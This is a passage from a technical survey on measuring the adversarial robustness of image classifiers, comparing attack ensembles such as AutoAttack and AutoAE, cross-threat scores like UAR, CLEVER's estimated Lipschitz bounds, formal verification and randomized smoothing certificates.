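Fixed attack settings make scores from different papers comparable and stop researchers from choosing settings that favour their own defence. Even small changes to the settings can change a ranking. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a reduced version of AutoAttack that leaves out FAB, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images. Its accuracies were about half a percentage point higher than those on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust models. This doesn't harm comparisons within the paper, because every model was tested the same way. But in early 2022, the eighth and ninth models on one RobustBench list had accuracies of 60.75% and 60.41%, so an extra half point would have moved the ninth above the eighth.

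People can design defences that happen to resist a fixed public test. RobustBench therefore accepts results from adaptive attacks and displays the best known robust accuracy for each model, whichever attack produced it. AutoAttack also flags its own result when it looks too high.

### Where AutoAttack and RobustBench stand now

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack the current standard tool, and RobustBench has used it on more than 120 models. RobustBench limits which models it accepts, as do Dai and colleagues, who require deterministic answers, nonzero gradients and no optimisation during classification. An AutoAttack score is therefore much better evidence about an ordinary adversarially trained network than about a model outside those limits.

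In 2025, Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less Is More?*, took AutoAttack apart to see which components earned their cost. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four models, one of which relies on masked gradients. Here are the attack success rates and average queries per image as they added each component, for one ordinary model and the masked one, under L∞ and without random starts or averaging over transformed inputs:

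| Components so far | Ordinary model | Queries | Masked model | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APGD-CE | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% | 142 |
| + APGD-T | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% | 629 |
| + FAB-T | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| + Square | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% | 1,818 |

FAB-T and Square also added almost nothing on the other two ordinary models. Melis and colleagues conclude that these last two components are not worth the extra computation on models without masking. FAB-T is mostly redundant rather than weak. It runs third, so it gets credit only for images that both versions of APGD missed, and in the 2020 tests it usually came within about a point of APGD-T on CIFAR-10.

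Square is useful as a safeguard because an evaluator rarely knows beforehand whether a model is masked. On the ordinary model, it used half of all the queries and broke no additional images, but on the masked model it broke 109 of the 244 images that had survived every other attack. To save queries, the evaluator could first try Square on a random sample of the surviving images. If it can break 45% of the survivors, the chance that it breaks none in a sample of 20 is less than one in 100,000.

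Another complaint is that AutoAttack is too strong for some comparisons. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that it pushed nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, so it used two simpler attacks, the fast gradient sign method and PGD, to tell these models apart. The weaker attacks spread the scores out, but some of the spread may arise because they happen to fail on certain models. Using a smaller perturbation budget, or measuring the minimum distortion for each image, would separate the models without weakening the search.

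### Building an ensemble automatically

Croce and Hein chose their four attacks by judgement. AutoAE, which Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) introduced in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, makes the choice with a greedy algorithm:

1. Run every candidate attack, at several numbers of steps, on a set of training images, and record which images each one breaks.
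2. Start with an empty ensemble.
3. For each candidate, count the images it would break that the ensemble has not already broken, and divide by the number of steps it takes.
4. Add the candidate with the highest ratio and return to step 3. Stop when no candidate breaks anything new, or when the best one would exceed the total allowance of steps.

In the example with ten inputs, suppose attack A takes 40 steps, B takes 10 and C takes 20. B is added first because it breaks 0.3 inputs per step, compared with 0.1 for each of the others. B has now broken inputs 3 and 4, which A also breaks, so A would add only two inputs for its 40 steps, while C would still add two for its 20. C is therefore added next, followed by A if enough of the allowance remains.

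A's contribution fell from four inputs to two because B had already broken the other two. An attack never adds more to a larger ensemble than to a smaller one inside it. This property, called submodularity, limits how far the greedy method can fall short of the best possible ensemble. Suppose the best ensemble takes T steps, and let the gap be the difference between its success rate and the current ensemble's. Running all of the best ensemble's attacks would close the gap in T steps, so at least one of them must gain at least gap/T per step. The greedy choice gains at least as much per step, so a choice that takes t steps multiplies the gap by at most 1 − t/T. After T steps the gap is below 1/e (about 37%) of its original size, so the ensemble achieves at least 63% of the best possible success rate.

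If the best ensemble would break 60% of the images, the ensemble built this way is guaranteed to break only 38%. The guarantee also covers only the candidate attacks and the model and images used to build the ensemble.

Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for L∞ and one for L2, each from a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, and tested them on 45 leading defences from RobustBench. The ensembles matched or beat both AutoAttack and another automatically built attack on all but one defence, and set a new best known result on 29. The improvements near the top of the ranking were tiny. For example, the accuracy of the first-ranked CIFAR-10 model under L∞ fell from 66.58% to 66.53%.

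All 11 of AutoAE's candidate attacks use gradients, so gradient masking could make all of them fail. Adding Square to the pool might not have helped, because the greedy rule drops any attack that doesn't break additional examples, and Square adds almost nothing on ordinary adversarially trained models. For an automatically built ensemble to withstand gradient masking, the models used to build it have to include some with masked gradients.

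Scionis and colleagues used a similar greedy rule for attacks that minimise distortion, but averaged the gains over 17 models instead of measuring them on one. They then compared their largest ensembles with AutoAttack on 13 other models, again measuring how close each came to the best results from their pool of attacks. Their ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models under L1, on 12 under L2 and on 10 under L∞. The comparison somewhat favours their ensembles, because they built them from the same pool that supplied those best results. This advantage can't explain why their ensemble beat AutoAttack by several points on the ImageNet model in the previous section, since an adversarial example counts no matter which attack finds it.

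### Scores across different kinds of attack

The attacks discussed so far share a threat model. A defender may also want to know how well a model copes with kinds of change it was not trained to resist. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) proposed a score for this called Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR). The paper uses attacks that bend the image, alter its JPEG compression, or add fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise, each optimised to cause errors.

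The sizes of such changes have no common unit. A fog setting of 8 and a snow setting of 8 have nothing to do with each other, so an attack could look strong merely because someone tested it at large sizes. UAR handles this by comparing the model with a specialist, a network trained against the attack in question:

UAR = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at six sizes) / (sum of the best specialist accuracies at those sizes)

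If a model averages 30% accuracy against fog and the specialists average 60%, its UAR is 50. If the specialists manage only 40%, the same 30% gives a UAR of 75. Kang and colleagues choose the six sizes separately for each attack:

1. Find the largest size at which a specialist does about as well as an ordinary model does on clean images.
2. Find the smallest size that either cuts a specialist's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people.
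3. Measure specialist accuracy at sizes between these limits, doubling each time.
4. Keep the six sizes whose accuracies best match those for a reference L∞ attack.

The wide range of attack sizes matters. One model trained against L2 changes seemed to resist image bending at small sizes, but not at larger ones. When OpenAI (2019) announced the score, it warned that too narrow a range could reverse the conclusions.

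The headline score is the mean UAR over six attacks that the model's designers should not have trained on. For an undefended network on a 100-class version of ImageNet, this mean was 14.0. Training against L∞ changes raised it to a peak of 42.3 at a training budget of 4 (on the 0–255 pixel scale). At a training budget of 32, the UAR against L∞ had risen from 72.1 to 88.1 but the mean had fallen to 31.8, a decline that an evaluation using only L∞ attacks would have missed.

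UAR has weaknesses too. It uses only one attack for each kind of change, and all of those attacks use gradients, so a model that masks its gradients could get a high score without being robust. The specialists are not the best possible models, so a good enough model could score over 100.

MultiRobustBench, the leaderboard of Dai and colleagues, tests 16 CIFAR-10 models against 180 attacks (nine types at 20 strengths each). For each attack, it divides the model's accuracy by that of a small specialist network. It ranks the models in two ways, by the average of the 180 ratios and by the lowest, each multiplied by 100.

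The best average score was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was 3.30. Because a specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, even the model with the best worst-case score must have an accuracy of 3.3% or less under at least one attack, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes. The top three models by worst-case score ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by average.

The worst-case score depends heavily on which attack is hardest. When Dai and colleagues trained one type of model for longer, its average score rose but its worst-case score fell. They found that the worst-case score had improved for every type of attack except elastic attacks, which bend the image, so this one type caused the overall worst-case score to fall. The average score can hide a complete failure, and it gives extra weight to any kind of change that appears in the panel several times. For example, two of the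 nine types alter JPEG compression.

A sensible compromise is to use the worst case for each input among attacks with the same threat model, and to report different threat models separately. For changes limited by perceptual distance, MultiRobustBench uses this worst case and counts an image as broken if either of two attacks breaks it. *RoBIC* (2021) takes the separation further and scores white-box and black-box attacks separately because they work by different mechanisms. If a reader needs one number across threat models, the scores should be weighted by how often the defender expects each kind of attack.

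Testing against many attacks takes a lot of computation. MultiRobustBench needed 2,880 evaluations and still covered only CIFAR-10. *Position* (2024) mentions a later suite of 18 attacks whose creators used only eight, at three strengths, to limit the computation needed for testing on ImageNet.

### The score remains an upper bound

An ensemble's score is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it is closer to the true value when the attacks' failures overlap less. Suppose three attacks each miss 20% of the images that have an adversarial example. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of those images. If they all miss the same images, the figure stays at 20%, no matter how many such attacks are added.

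Real attacks are often close to the second case. OpenAI found that L∞ and L2 attacks give very similar information about a model. On the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, AutoAttack's four components together lowered accuracy by only 0.24 percentage points more than APGD-T alone. These results alone can't show whether other attacks would lower that model's accuracy much further.

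For some models, a proof can limit how far the combined score could be above the true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on an MNIST classifier and lowered its robust accuracy from the 96.38% reported in its original paper to 93.96%. The model had a certified lower bound of 93.32%, so AutoAttack's score was at most 0.64 percentage points too high.

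## Measuring robustness by a bound that holds for every attack

A lower bound on an input's minimum distortion is a distance within which no change can alter the model's answer, whatever attack produces it. An attack supplies an upper bound, so the gap between the two bounds would show how far off each could be. Researchers can estimate a lower bound by sampling gradients, which works on almost any network but guarantees nothing, or they can prove one, which takes far more computation or a specially built model.

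### From a logit gap to a safe distance

Suppose a model gives the correct class a higher logit than some wrong class, and let g(x) be the gap between the two logits. An attacker who wants that wrong answer must reduce g to zero. The distance the input must move depends on how steeply g can fall.

The Lipschitz constant L measures this steepness. It is the smallest number for which

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

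holds for every pair of inputs x and y. When an attacker adds a change δ, the gap can therefore fall by at most L · ‖δ‖:

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L · ‖δ‖

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ < g(x)/L, so no change smaller than g(x)/L can make the wrong class overtake the correct one. The safe distance for the input is the smallest g(x)/L over all wrong classes.

For a smooth function, L is the largest norm of its gradient. Weng and colleagues use the largest norm within a ball of radius R around the input, called the local Lipschitz constant. This is usually smaller than the constant for all inputs, so it gives a longer safe distance, but the argument then holds only inside the ball, so they cap the result at R. The norm used for the gradient depends on the norm used for the attacker's budget. For L2 changes, it is the gradient's ordinary length. For L∞ changes, it is the sum of the absolute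 values of the gradient's entries, because the attacker can change every pixel at once.

On a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so g(x)/L equals the minimum distortion. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both g and L by 100, so the bound stays the same and passes the rescaling test that the adversarial hypervolume failed.

If the gap is 3.0 and the largest gradient norm is 2.0, the safe distance is 3.0/2.0 = 1.5. Now suppose the evaluator doesn't know the largest norm and estimates it by sampling gradients at random points, where the largest norm is only 1.0. The estimated safe distance is then 3.0. If an attack finds an adversarial example at a distance of 1.8, the estimate is wrong, but the true bound of 1.5 still holds. The gap fell by 3.0 over a distance of 1.8, so the gradient norm must reach at least 3.0/1.8 ≈ 1.67 somewhere along the way, which is higher than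 any norm in the sample.

The largest sampled gradient can be smaller than the true maximum but never larger, so any error makes the model look more robust than it is, just as a failed attack does.

### How CLEVER estimates the steepest slope

CLEVER tries to correct this error with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For one image and one wrong class, it works like this:

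1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the image.
2. Calculate the gradient of g at each point, and keep only the largest norm.
3. Repeat until there are 500 of these maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima.
5. Take the upper end of the fitted distribution as the estimate of L.
6. Divide the logit gap by this estimate, and cap the result at 5.

To cover every wrong answer, the evaluator repeats the procedure for each wrong class and keeps the lowest score.

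The choice of distribution comes from a theorem about the maximum of many independent samples. If its distribution settles into a stable shape as the sample grows, that shape belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end, as the gradient norm of a Lipschitz function must. Its cumulative distribution is

G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a

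where b and c set its spread and shape, and a is the value that no maximum can exceed. The fitted a can lie above every gradient norm in the sample, which is how CLEVER can allow for steeper points that the sample missed.

Weng and colleagues tested how well the distribution fitted, and on every network the test accepted the fit for at least 93% of images. But a good fit to the sampled maxima provides little evidence about regions that the samples never reached. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions, and its gradient is constant within each. If the steepest region fills one billionth of the ball, the chance that at least one of 512,000 samples lands in it is about 0.05%, and the other maxima may give no sign that it exists.

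Sampling is also slow. On one graphics card, a batch of 1,024 points took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, a small ImageNet classifier, and 8.9 seconds for the larger Inception-v3. At 500 batches, each combination of image and wrong class takes about 24 minutes for MobileNet and 74 minutes for Inception-v3. However, Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave similar scores.

### How the scores compared with attacks and exact values

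Weng and colleagues calculated CLEVER scores for 11 networks, four each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. They compared the scores with the distortions found by the Carlini–Wagner attack and by a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method, both of which succeeded on every image. These are the average L2 results for the ImageNet networks, with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target:

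| Network | Carlini–Wagner distortion | CLEVER score | Images with a score above the distortion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |

Most CLEVER scores are below the distortions found by the attacks, but similar in size. Weng and colleagues concluded that CLEVER agrees well with attacks, and that the Carlini–Wagner attack must be close to the best possible.

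However, the two columns of averages rank the three networks in opposite orders. This could be due to chance, since the attack distortions are so close together and there are only about 100 images, but the comparison gives no reason to trust CLEVER to rank these networks.

The last column is worse for CLEVER as a lower bound, because every image counted there has an adversarial example at a distance smaller than its score. Weng and colleagues note that the scores exceeded these distances by a fairly small amount on Inception-v3. The gap was larger on a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, where the average score was 0.599 and the average distortion was 0.262 when the target was the most likely wrong class. The average L2 score exceeded the average Carlini–Wagner distortion in five of the 33 combinations of network and target, which can only happen if some individual scores are too high.

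With L∞ changes, the usual problem was instead that the score fell far below the change an attack needed. On Inception-v3, the average score for random targets was 0.002, while the iterative fast gradient sign method needed a change of 0.012. These two numbers alone don't show whether the sixfold gap arises because the score is too low or because the attack is too weak.

A better test compares the estimate with the exact Lipschitz constant, which is possible on very small networks. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) turns the calculation into an optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly. On networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s, CLEVER's estimate of the constant was 37% too low on average, an error that makes the safe distance about 1.6 times as long as it should be. Taking the largest sampled gradient without the extreme-value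 fit gave an estimate 42% too low, so the fit corrected only a small part of the error. On networks trained on artificial data, CLEVER's estimate was 28% too high.

*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports much closer agreement, with CLEVER's estimates on average about 1% below those of a mathematically validated method. But at one point in one network's training, CLEVER estimated the constant at about 127, when at every other point it was below 4. The validated method showed that 127 was wrong, but someone with only the CLEVER result could not have known whether the network had briefly become very fragile.

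Better sampling can't fully solve this. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* also proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a good approximation of the constant for every ReLU network.

### The dispute over estimated bounds

Goodfellow raised the main objection, that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample was the pixel-rounding staircase described earlier, which hides a fragile network's gradients. The estimate of L is then zero, so the CLEVER score rises to its cap.

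Goodfellow replaced each jump in the staircase with a steep ramp to make the function Lipschitz, anticipating the objection that CLEVER applies only to Lipschitz functions. The ramps can be as narrow as one likes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so 512,000 sampled images contain about 1.6 billion values. If the ramps take up one trillionth of the staircase, the chance that any of these values falls on a ramp is about 0.2%.

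CLEVER's estimate is wrong here, but knowing the exact constant would not make the score useful. The slope on ramps that narrow is a trillion times steeper than before, so the true value of g(x)/L is practically zero. That bound is correct, but it is far below the network's minimum distortion, which has hardly changed because rounding to 255 levels barely alters an image.

Goodfellow also pointed out that computers round every number, so no non-constant function computed on them is strictly Lipschitz. Units inside a network can saturate until their gradients round to zero, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

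Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the concern does not apply if the evaluator knows how the model works. CLEVER uses logits, which avoids the saturated softmax of defensive distillation, and it samples widely enough to reach beyond small regions of misleading gradient. For layers such as the staircase, they used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique borrowed from attackers. The evaluator runs the staircase as usual to calculate the model's output, but calculates the gradient as if the staircase returned its input unchanged.

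They tested this on 100 images with DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, and two transformations that hide gradients. With random target classes, the average score was 0.356 for the plain network, 0.262 with each colour channel cut from 8 bits to 3, and 0.278 with JPEG compression. The transformations no longer produced falsely high scores.

This resolves the staircase example in practice, because an evaluator who knows that a layer hides gradients and that its output is close to its input can get a sensible score. Goodfellow had already acknowledged that a user aware of the problem might be able to work around it.

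His main objection still stands because the repaired score is estimated from sampled gradients and can miss the steepest region, as it did on Inception-v3, where nobody had hidden any gradients. BPDA also needs a person to find the layer responsible and choose a replacement for it. This is the same work an adaptive attack requires, and it makes the score depend on the evaluator's skill, which CLEVER was supposed to avoid. Using logits does not help with units that saturate deeper inside the network. The test compared average scores with and without the transformations, but did not attack the transformed networks to check whether individual scores were too high.

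The reply also introduces a second version of CLEVER that accounts for curvature. This version still has to estimate a maximum, now the maximum curvature, so the same objection applies.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats Goodfellow's argument and describes CLEVER as having a soundness problem. In practice, a guaranteed bound is easy to confuse with an estimate of one. The manual for a widely used software package, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), defines the CLEVER score's target as a distance within which the predicted class cannot change, and only afterwards explains that the algorithm relies on an estimate.

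### Formal verification

A proof replaces the sampled maximum with a value that the true maximum cannot exceed. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), which shares several authors with the CLEVER papers, compares both approaches on an MNIST network small enough for an exact calculation. It has two layers with 20 units in each. These are average L∞ distances over 100 images:

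| Method | Distance |
| --- | --- |
| Fast proved bound | 0.031 |
| CLEVER | 0.043 |
| Exact minimum distortion | 0.078 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.081 |

CLEVER did well here. Its average was below the exact value, which is the safe side, and closer to it than the proved bound was. On a larger network, where the exact value is not available, a reader could not check this, but the proved bound would still be safe.

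Formal verification usually works on the logit gap directly, without a Lipschitz constant. A verifier searches for the smallest value the gap can take within the budget. If this value is positive for every wrong class, no adversarial example exists within that budget.

A tiny network shows how this works. It has one input x, which the attacker can set anywhere from −1 to 1. Two hidden units both compute ReLU(x), which turns negative values into 0, and the logit gap is the first unit minus the second, plus 0.4. The units always cancel, so the gap is always 0.4 and the network is robust. Three standard techniques give different answers:

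- **Interval bounds** track the lowest and highest value of each unit. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so the lowest possible gap appears to be 0 − 1 + 0.4 = −0.6. This combines values that the two units can never have at the same time.
- **Linear bounds** keep each unit between two straight lines, here 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. The lowest gap is now 0.5x − (0.5x + 0.5) + 0.4 = −0.1. This is closer, but it still doesn't prove robustness.
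- **Branch and bound** splits the problem into x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0. Within each half, both units are exactly straight lines, and the lowest gap is 0.4. The proof succeeds.

Each unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so complete verifiers, which always reach an answer, take exponential time in the worst case. Incomplete verifiers stop at an inconclusive bound, such as −0.1, and do not certify the input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust, so it cannot exceed true robust accuracy.

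The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, took first place among 13 tools in the 2026 round of the main verification competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it uses gradient ascent to make the linear bounds as tight as possible, then adds branch and bound, and runs mostly on graphics cards.

Even a proof depends on assumptions about arithmetic. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds every result. Ladner and colleagues report that earlier rounds of the competition allowed a small tolerance when checking adversarial examples. In principle, one tool could then prove that no adversarial example existed while another submitted one, and the organisers would have to accept both. In 2026 they required every submitted input to stay strictly within the budget, and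 ran it through one fixed version of the software. They acknowledge that examples extremely close to the decision boundary can still change status depending on how the computation is done. Anyone reporting a certificate as a metric should therefore name the software and numerical precision for which it holds.

Designers can also build a network so that its Lipschitz constant is easy to bound. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, but in an ordinary network this product can be far too large. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, whatever the network's true constant. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps every layer's constant at 1 or below, so the product is also at most 1. A single pass through the network then gives a proven safe distance for each image, without sampling or search. This method can measure only models built this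 way.

### Randomized smoothing

For large networks, the main alternative is to build a new classifier from the original that is easier to certify. Randomized smoothing makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the original network on every noisy copy, and returns the most common answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer cannot change within an L2 radius of

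R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is the probability of the most common answer under noise, p_B is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, evaluators often use the simpler and more cautious R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. The reasoning behind this considers every classifier that could give the correct answer on 90% of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues show that the one most easily fooled by a change δ has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. On that classifier, the change lowers the probability of the correct answer to

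Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

The probability of the correct answer under noise stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), so the correct answer remains the most common one. The proof uses only the original network's answers under noise, so masked gradients cannot affect it and it applies to networks of any size.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so evaluators estimate it. The procedure in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) is typical:

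1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer.
2. Classify 10,000 new noisy copies and count how often that answer appears.
3. Calculate a lower limit for p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If this limit is at least one half, put it into the formula. Otherwise, abstain.

If 9,000 of the 10,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit is about 0.890 and the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.61. CLEVER also relies on sampling, but nobody knows how likely its samples are to miss the steepest gradient, whereas here the evaluator knows the probability of an error and can reduce it.

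The number of samples also limits how large a radius can be certified. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit for p_A is about 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. Using 100,000 copies takes ten times the work but raises the maximum radius only to 3.8σ. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics card.

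These limits are a quick way to check published figures. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 with σ = 0.25. That radius is 3σ, which is within the limits. The paper also reports 8.52% at a radius of 2.0 with the same noise, but the standard formula could not certify a radius of 8σ with any practical number of samples, so this figure would need a different kind of proof.

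More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, but only 12% at a radius of 3.0 with σ = 1. This increase in σ also reduced accuracy on clean images from 67% to 44%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) eases this trade-off by choosing a noise level for each input. It proves that the guarantee still holds if the noise level is constant throughout the certified region.

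The main limitation of a smoothing certificate as a robustness metric is that it applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network may be completely vulnerable to attack even if it almost always answers correctly under random noise. A defender gets the certified guarantee only by deploying the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each answer.

### The gap between proofs and attacks

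When a verifier and an attack test the same model on the same images, true robust accuracy lies between their results. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both figures for networks trained to be easy to verify. The training penalises poor interval bounds and makes each network imitate an adversarially trained "teacher". The verifier was α,β-CROWN, the attack was AutoAttack, and the budgets are for L∞ changes. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images.

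| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | 94.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% | 31.14% |

The CIFAR-10 model's true robust accuracy at 8/255 is between 35.84% and 36.69%. No future attack can push it below 35.84%, which is 0.85 percentage points under the upper bound.

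Its teacher had 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma put its certified accuracy at about zero. The teacher's true robust accuracy could be anywhere between about zero and 41.99%. The teacher ranks above the student by AutoAttack accuracy but below it by certified accuracy, and neither result shows which model is more robust.

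Certified accuracy thus depends on how easy a network is to verify as well as on how robust it is. The same paper has a cleaner comparison of two training methods that used the same teacher, software and verifier on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. One model had 65.20% certified accuracy and 68.38% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the other had 59.80% and 69.97%. The second model's larger gap could come from adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed or from robust images that the verifier failed to certify.

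The best certified accuracy is also well below the best accuracy under attack. The highest certified accuracy that Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 40.39%, from SortNet, a network with a built-in Lipschitz limit. The leading model in the 2022 tests of AutoAE, described in the previous section, had 66.53% accuracy under attack. The 26-point gap may be partly due to robustness that nobody can yet prove and partly to attacks that nobody has yet found.

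Hu and colleagues' largest model has two billion parameters and reaches 41.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 36/255. A version trained for larger changes reaches 22.4% at a radius of 1, which is enough to alter 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps out of 255. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to certify 37% at a radius of 1, but their certificates have a small chance of error and need thousands of passes through the model for each image. Hu and colleagues' certificates are deterministic and need only one pass.

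Models with a narrow gap are useful for testing other metrics. For the CIFAR-10 model with 35.84% certified accuracy, the evaluator already knows whether an attack at 8/255 can succeed on more than 99% of the test images, so most errors in a new score would be easy to detect. But such models are unusual because they are trained to make interval bounds tight, which tends to produce smooth, predictable networks. A score that works on them may still fail on a network that cannot be verified.

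## Measuring robustness by indirect signals from the model

Verifiers cannot handle most large networks, and a full set of attacks can take hours. Several research groups have therefore looked for signs of robustness in quantities a network already produces, such as its logits or the features it computes for ordinary images. Some of the resulting scores take only seconds to compute. Whether to trust a score depends on how its signal relates to minimum distortion and on the quality of the attacks its designers compared it with.

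### How far an attacker can move the output

Yu and colleagues, who showed that a distilled digit classifier passes PGD and fails the Carlini–Wagner attack, also proposed a score that rates this classifier correctly. For an input x it is

ψ(x) = 1 / max D(P(x), P(x + δ))

where the maximum covers every change δ within the budget. P is the model's output as a set of probabilities. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A high score means that no permitted change moves the output far.

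If P came from the softmax function, multiplying the logits by 100 would change the score. Yu and colleagues use a different normalisation:

1. Divide every logit by the largest absolute value among them.
2. Add 1, so that no value is negative.
3. Divide by the total, so that the values sum to 1.

With ten classes, a logit of 5 for one class and 0 for the rest become probabilities of 2/11 and 1/11. Logits of 500 and 0 give exactly the same result. Yu and colleagues tested this on a convolutional network (ConvNet) for CIFAR-10 by rescaling the weights of its last layer:

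| Network and version of the score | Original | Logits × 100 | Logits ÷ 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended, softmax | 0.96 | 0.012 | 1,678 |
| Undefended, normalised | 58.3 | 59.5 | 57.9 |
| Adversarially trained, softmax | 39.6 | 5.33 | 377,443 |
| Adversarially trained, normalised | 182.5 | 183.1 | 177.4 |

In theory the normalised scores should not change, so the remaining differences probably come from the search for the maximum. These differences can be larger than in this table. The score of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 fell from 193.0 to 172.5 when its logits were 100 times smaller.

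The normalisation cancels the effect of multiplying every logit by a constant, but not the effect of adding a constant to every logit. Adding 100 to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities or any decision, but it can change the score. In the ten-class example, if the worst change moves the logit of 5 from the correct class to a wrong one, the addition raises the score from about 16 to about 17,000. Subtracting the average logit before step 1 would fix this.

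The main evidence for the score comes from distillation and gradient inhibition, two defences that make gradients vanish. The perturbation budgets are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and both attacks take 30 steps.

| Dataset and defence | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Carlini–Wagner | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, none | 3.5% | 0.5% | 89.8 |
| MNIST, distillation | 97.1% | 0.0% | 70.5 |
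| MNIST, gradient inhibition | 97.8% | 0.0% | 87.0 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 92.3% | 90.3% | 958.4 |
| CIFAR-10, none | 0.1% | 0.0% | 58.3 |
| CIFAR-10, distillation | 72.3% | 0.0% | 60.5 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient inhibition | 79.7% | 0.1% | 70.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 39.6% | 38.7% | 182.6 |

PGD puts both defences ahead of adversarial training, but the score keeps them close to the undefended models, where they belong.

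The score still depends partly on an attack, because Yu and colleagues search for the maximum by gradient ascent, as PGD does, but with a different loss. If the search misses the worst change, the measured divergence is too small and the model looks more robust than it is. On Goodfellow's pixel-rounding staircase, this search would stall as PGD does, and the score would be enormous. The normalisation removes only one cause of gradient masking, the saturated softmax, and the Carlini–Wagner loss removes it too. In every row where the score corrects PGD's result, 30 steps of Carlini–Wagner also correct it, so these tests don't show that the score reveals anything a second attack would miss.

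A second attack is still worth running. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) describes a defence that strongly resists standard gradient attacks but loses almost all its accuracy under APGD with the difference of logits ratio loss.

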